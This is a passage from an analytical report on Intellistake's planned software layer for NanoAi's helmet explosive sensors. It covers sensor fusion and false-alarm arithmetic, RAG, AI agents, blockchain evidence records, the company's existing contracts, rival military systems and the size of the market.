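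### From a sensor reading to an alert

Thomas and Pulse 2.0 list the main parts of the software plan. NanoAi says its platform already includes machine learning, location and real-time processing. Intellistake would add AI agents, retrieval-augmented generation, software to combine data from many sensors, device management and a blockchain record. No public design shows how these parts would connect, so the sequence here is a reconstruction. It follows a patrol with helmet sensors walking past a parked car.

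The software first has to collect readings in a common format, each with a time, a sensor number and a measure of signal strength. Otherwise it could not determine whether two soldiers' sensors had reacted to the same car or to different cars ten minutes apart. The sensors would also need to store readings when the patrol lost its radio connection. A machine-learning model could then compare each signal with known patterns and estimate how likely it is to come from an explosive.

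The next job is to combine several sensors, which can reduce false alarms. Suppose that one parked car in 1,000 contains a bomb, and that a sensor detects 90% of bombs but also raises an alarm at 5% of harmless cars. (These figures are invented, since NanoAi has published no false-alarm rate.) After one alarm, the probability of a bomb is

$$P = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

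or about 1.8%. If two sensors both raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the probability rises to about 24%. But requiring both to agree would also lower the detection rate from 90% to 81%.

The improvement depends on the errors being independent, but two identical sensors in the same street may well make the same error. Exhaust fumes that set off one will probably set off the other. In the worst case, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 1.8%. A different kind of device, such as a camera or a radar, would be more useful because exhaust fumes are unlikely to set it off.

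The patrol also needs to know where the threat is. Satellite positioning gives the helmet's location, which may be enough, because NanoAi has reported detection at ten feet and ordinary satellite positioning can be off by more than that. NanoAi also mentions triangulation, which finds a source from directions or distances measured at several points. A vapour sensor measures neither directly, and wind can move the strongest reading well away from the source. Triangulation would be more useful with a much longer detection range.

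At this point the system could warn the patrol. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, would help with follow-up questions, such as whether anyone had reported the same car before. A language model trained on general text would not have that information and might make up an answer. With RAG, a program searches the unit's records for relevant entries and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then base its answer on those entries, which a user can check.

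Ordinary RAG is poorly suited to live sensor readings. As NVIDIA's *Streaming Data to RAG* explains, these systems usually load data in batches, which limits their use in emergencies and live monitoring. NVIDIA offers developers an example that processes live data streams instead. Intellistake would need something similar, or an alarm from a minute ago might be missing from the answer. The warning itself should not depend on a language model, because a simple threshold on the helmet can trigger it faster and keeps working without a connection.

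AI agents could save time by acting on the alert. While the patrol moves away, an agent might send the location to a bomb-disposal team, ask a drone operator for a second look and draft a report. But automatic action makes a false alarm more harmful, because an agent could close a road or divert a team from a real bomb. A sensible design would let agents gather information freely but require a person to approve anything disruptive.

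Device management is probably essential, because a sensor that raises no alarm may be in clean air or may have a flat battery. Someone has to know which sensors are charged, when a technician last calibrated them and which software version each one runs. The same system could send out updates if NanoAi learned to recognise another explosive.

The last part is the blockchain record, which Intellistake wants to use for chain of custody, the documented history of who had a piece of evidence and what they did with it. Police might need that history if a detection led to a prosecution and the defence argued that someone had changed the data.

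A common method uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one digit of the file changes the hash. Each new entry on the ledger includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old reading breaks the chain after it. If several organisations keep copies, one of them cannot quietly rewrite the whole record.

The idea is feasible. CISSAN's *D4.4 Updated Network Logging System* (2025) describes a prototype that uses the Bitcoin blockchain to keep a tamper-evident log of sensor events. But the ledger protects a reading only after it enters the record. If a helmet sensor mistook cleaning fluid in a car for an explosive, the software would store "explosive detected". A court could later confirm that nobody had changed the entry, even though the detection was wrong.

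The record could still help expose the mistake if it included the raw signal, which an expert could reanalyse. It would also show how often the sensor had given false alarms, information that would interest NanoAi's competitors and defence lawyers. For many customers, a conventional log with digital signatures would do the same job more simply. A blockchain is most useful when several organisations need a shared record and none trusts another to keep it.

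### What Intellistake has built so far

Dussault says Intellistake has been building systems that combine complex information for decision-makers. The best-documented example is a C$278,000 contract, dated 5 February 2026, with PowerBank, a developer of solar and battery projects. It covers a public-facing AI agent on PowerBank's website and a version of IntelliScope, Intellistake's suite of AI agents, for internal business analysis.

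In an update on the contract, Intellistake reported that it had finished the website agent and that PowerBank was testing it. The agent presents current public information about PowerBank and must stay within set disclosure limits. By 11 June, Intellistake (2026) had reported delivering a working agent system and earning its first enterprise revenue.

The amounts are still small. Intellistake had C$46,410 in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If all of it came from PowerBank, the company had recognised about 17% of the contract's value by the end of March. The percentage could be lower, because the revenue may include rewards from running validators. Intellistake's June review of its first year did not mention the larger software contract from April.

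IntelliScope was not originally defence software. In August 2025, when the suite was moving from internal testing to trials with businesses, Intellistake planned to extend it to mining, finance and supply chains. Austen, which Intellistake (2026) opened to outside testers in July, has even less to do with sensors. It generates text that imitates the user's writing style.

The table compares the sensor plan with the nearest work that Intellistake has announced.

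| Part of the plan | Nearest existing work |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Current company information for PowerBank's agent |
| Combining sensors | None apparent |
| Finding the location | None apparent at Intellistake, though NanoAi says its platform does this |
| RAG and AI agents | PowerBank's agent, IntelliScope and Austen |
| Managing devices | None apparent for sensors |
| Blockchain record | A validator on the Fetch.ai network |

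Intellistake's experience is most relevant to answering questions from records. It has the least experience with the parts closest to the sensor, where a mistake could be fatal. Running a validator requires some of the same technical knowledge as designing a record that courts would accept, but it is a different job. Before the NanoAi agreement, Intellistake's closest link to physical sensing may have been its US$500,000 investment in Orbit AI, which is developing a satellite network for computing, communication and remote sensing.

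Intellistake might also need different computers for military work. It runs IntelliScope on reserved capacity in Sweden, through a Swiss operator, and advertises this as a way to keep data beyond the reach of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from technology companies. That could attract European businesses, but the US Department of Defense generally requires cloud providers to keep its data in the United States or on the department's premises.

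Google Finance lists eight employees at Intellistake. The company can hire contractors, and NanoAi's engineers would join it if the purchase closed. AI tools also let a small team write software much faster than it could a few years ago. They do less to shorten field trials, security reviews and military purchasing, which are likely to take much of the time.

### Whether the military lacks a software layer

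Intellistake's claim that operators lack software to combine their sensor data is hard to defend when stated so broadly. One of the best counterexamples comes from the company whose helmet rail NanoAi plans to use.

In October 2025, Gentex (2025) announced that it was expanding its work with Anduril, a large American defence technology company, on a system called EagleEye. Gentex supplies the helmet and communications, while Anduril supplies command software, displays and what Gentex calls "distributed sensing capabilities". The companies intend EagleEye to give the wearer an AI-assisted view of the surroundings and connect the helmet to a wider military network.

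EagleEye builds on the US Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command programme, which Gentex says connects soldiers to the tactical network. American forces also use the Team Awareness Kit, a map application that shows team members' locations and accepts plug-ins for other data.

Intellistake may still be right in a narrower sense, that there is no good software for combining vapour readings from a group of helmets. EagleEye was in development when Gentex announced the expanded partnership, and Gentex did not mention explosives or chemical sensors. But a specialised component could fill that gap, and an army that already had a command system would probably want NanoAi's alerts to appear there instead of on another screen.

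This could help NanoAi, which might sell sensors without waiting for Intellistake to build a complete platform. It is less helpful to Intellistake's case for the purchase, because if Anduril or another contractor supplies the software that combines the data and alerts the soldier, Intellistake may be left managing devices, keeping records and interpreting NanoAi's own signals.

### The defence budget and the reachable market

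Most of the trillion-dollar US defence budget that Intellistake cited in August goes to salaries, fuel, ships, aircraft and other things unrelated to NanoAi. The company's other figure, reported by BetaKit, was for the defence AI and analytics market. That market is closer to NanoAi's business, but it includes software for many other tasks, and much larger companies already compete in it.

A better estimate would multiply the number of helmets that have a RAILINK rail by the share of users who want an explosives sensor and by the sensor's price. None of these numbers is public. Suppose there are 20,000 such helmets, one user in ten wants the sensor, and each sensor costs US$5,000. NanoAi would sell 2,000 sensors for US$10 million, or 0.001% of a trillion dollars. Even if all 20,000 users bought one, sales would total US$100 million, spread over several years.

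In November 2025, Gentex announced a third-year option on its contract for the Advanced Combat Helmet Generation II, with a headline value of $38.4 million. That money is for helmets, while NanoAi would be selling an optional accessory for a different Gentex product, probably to a smaller group of users.

The estimate could be too low. Customers might replace sensors every few years or pay for software subscriptions. Gentex could also introduce NanoAi to foreign buyers, since Gentex announced in August 2026 that it was equipping 20 NATO nations. The planned versions for drones, robots, vehicles and entryways could add sales. An entryway sensor may be an easier first product than a helmet sensor, because it could use mains power and a fan and would not have to be light. But NanoAi does not appear to have announced a manufacturing partner or a customer for any of those versions.
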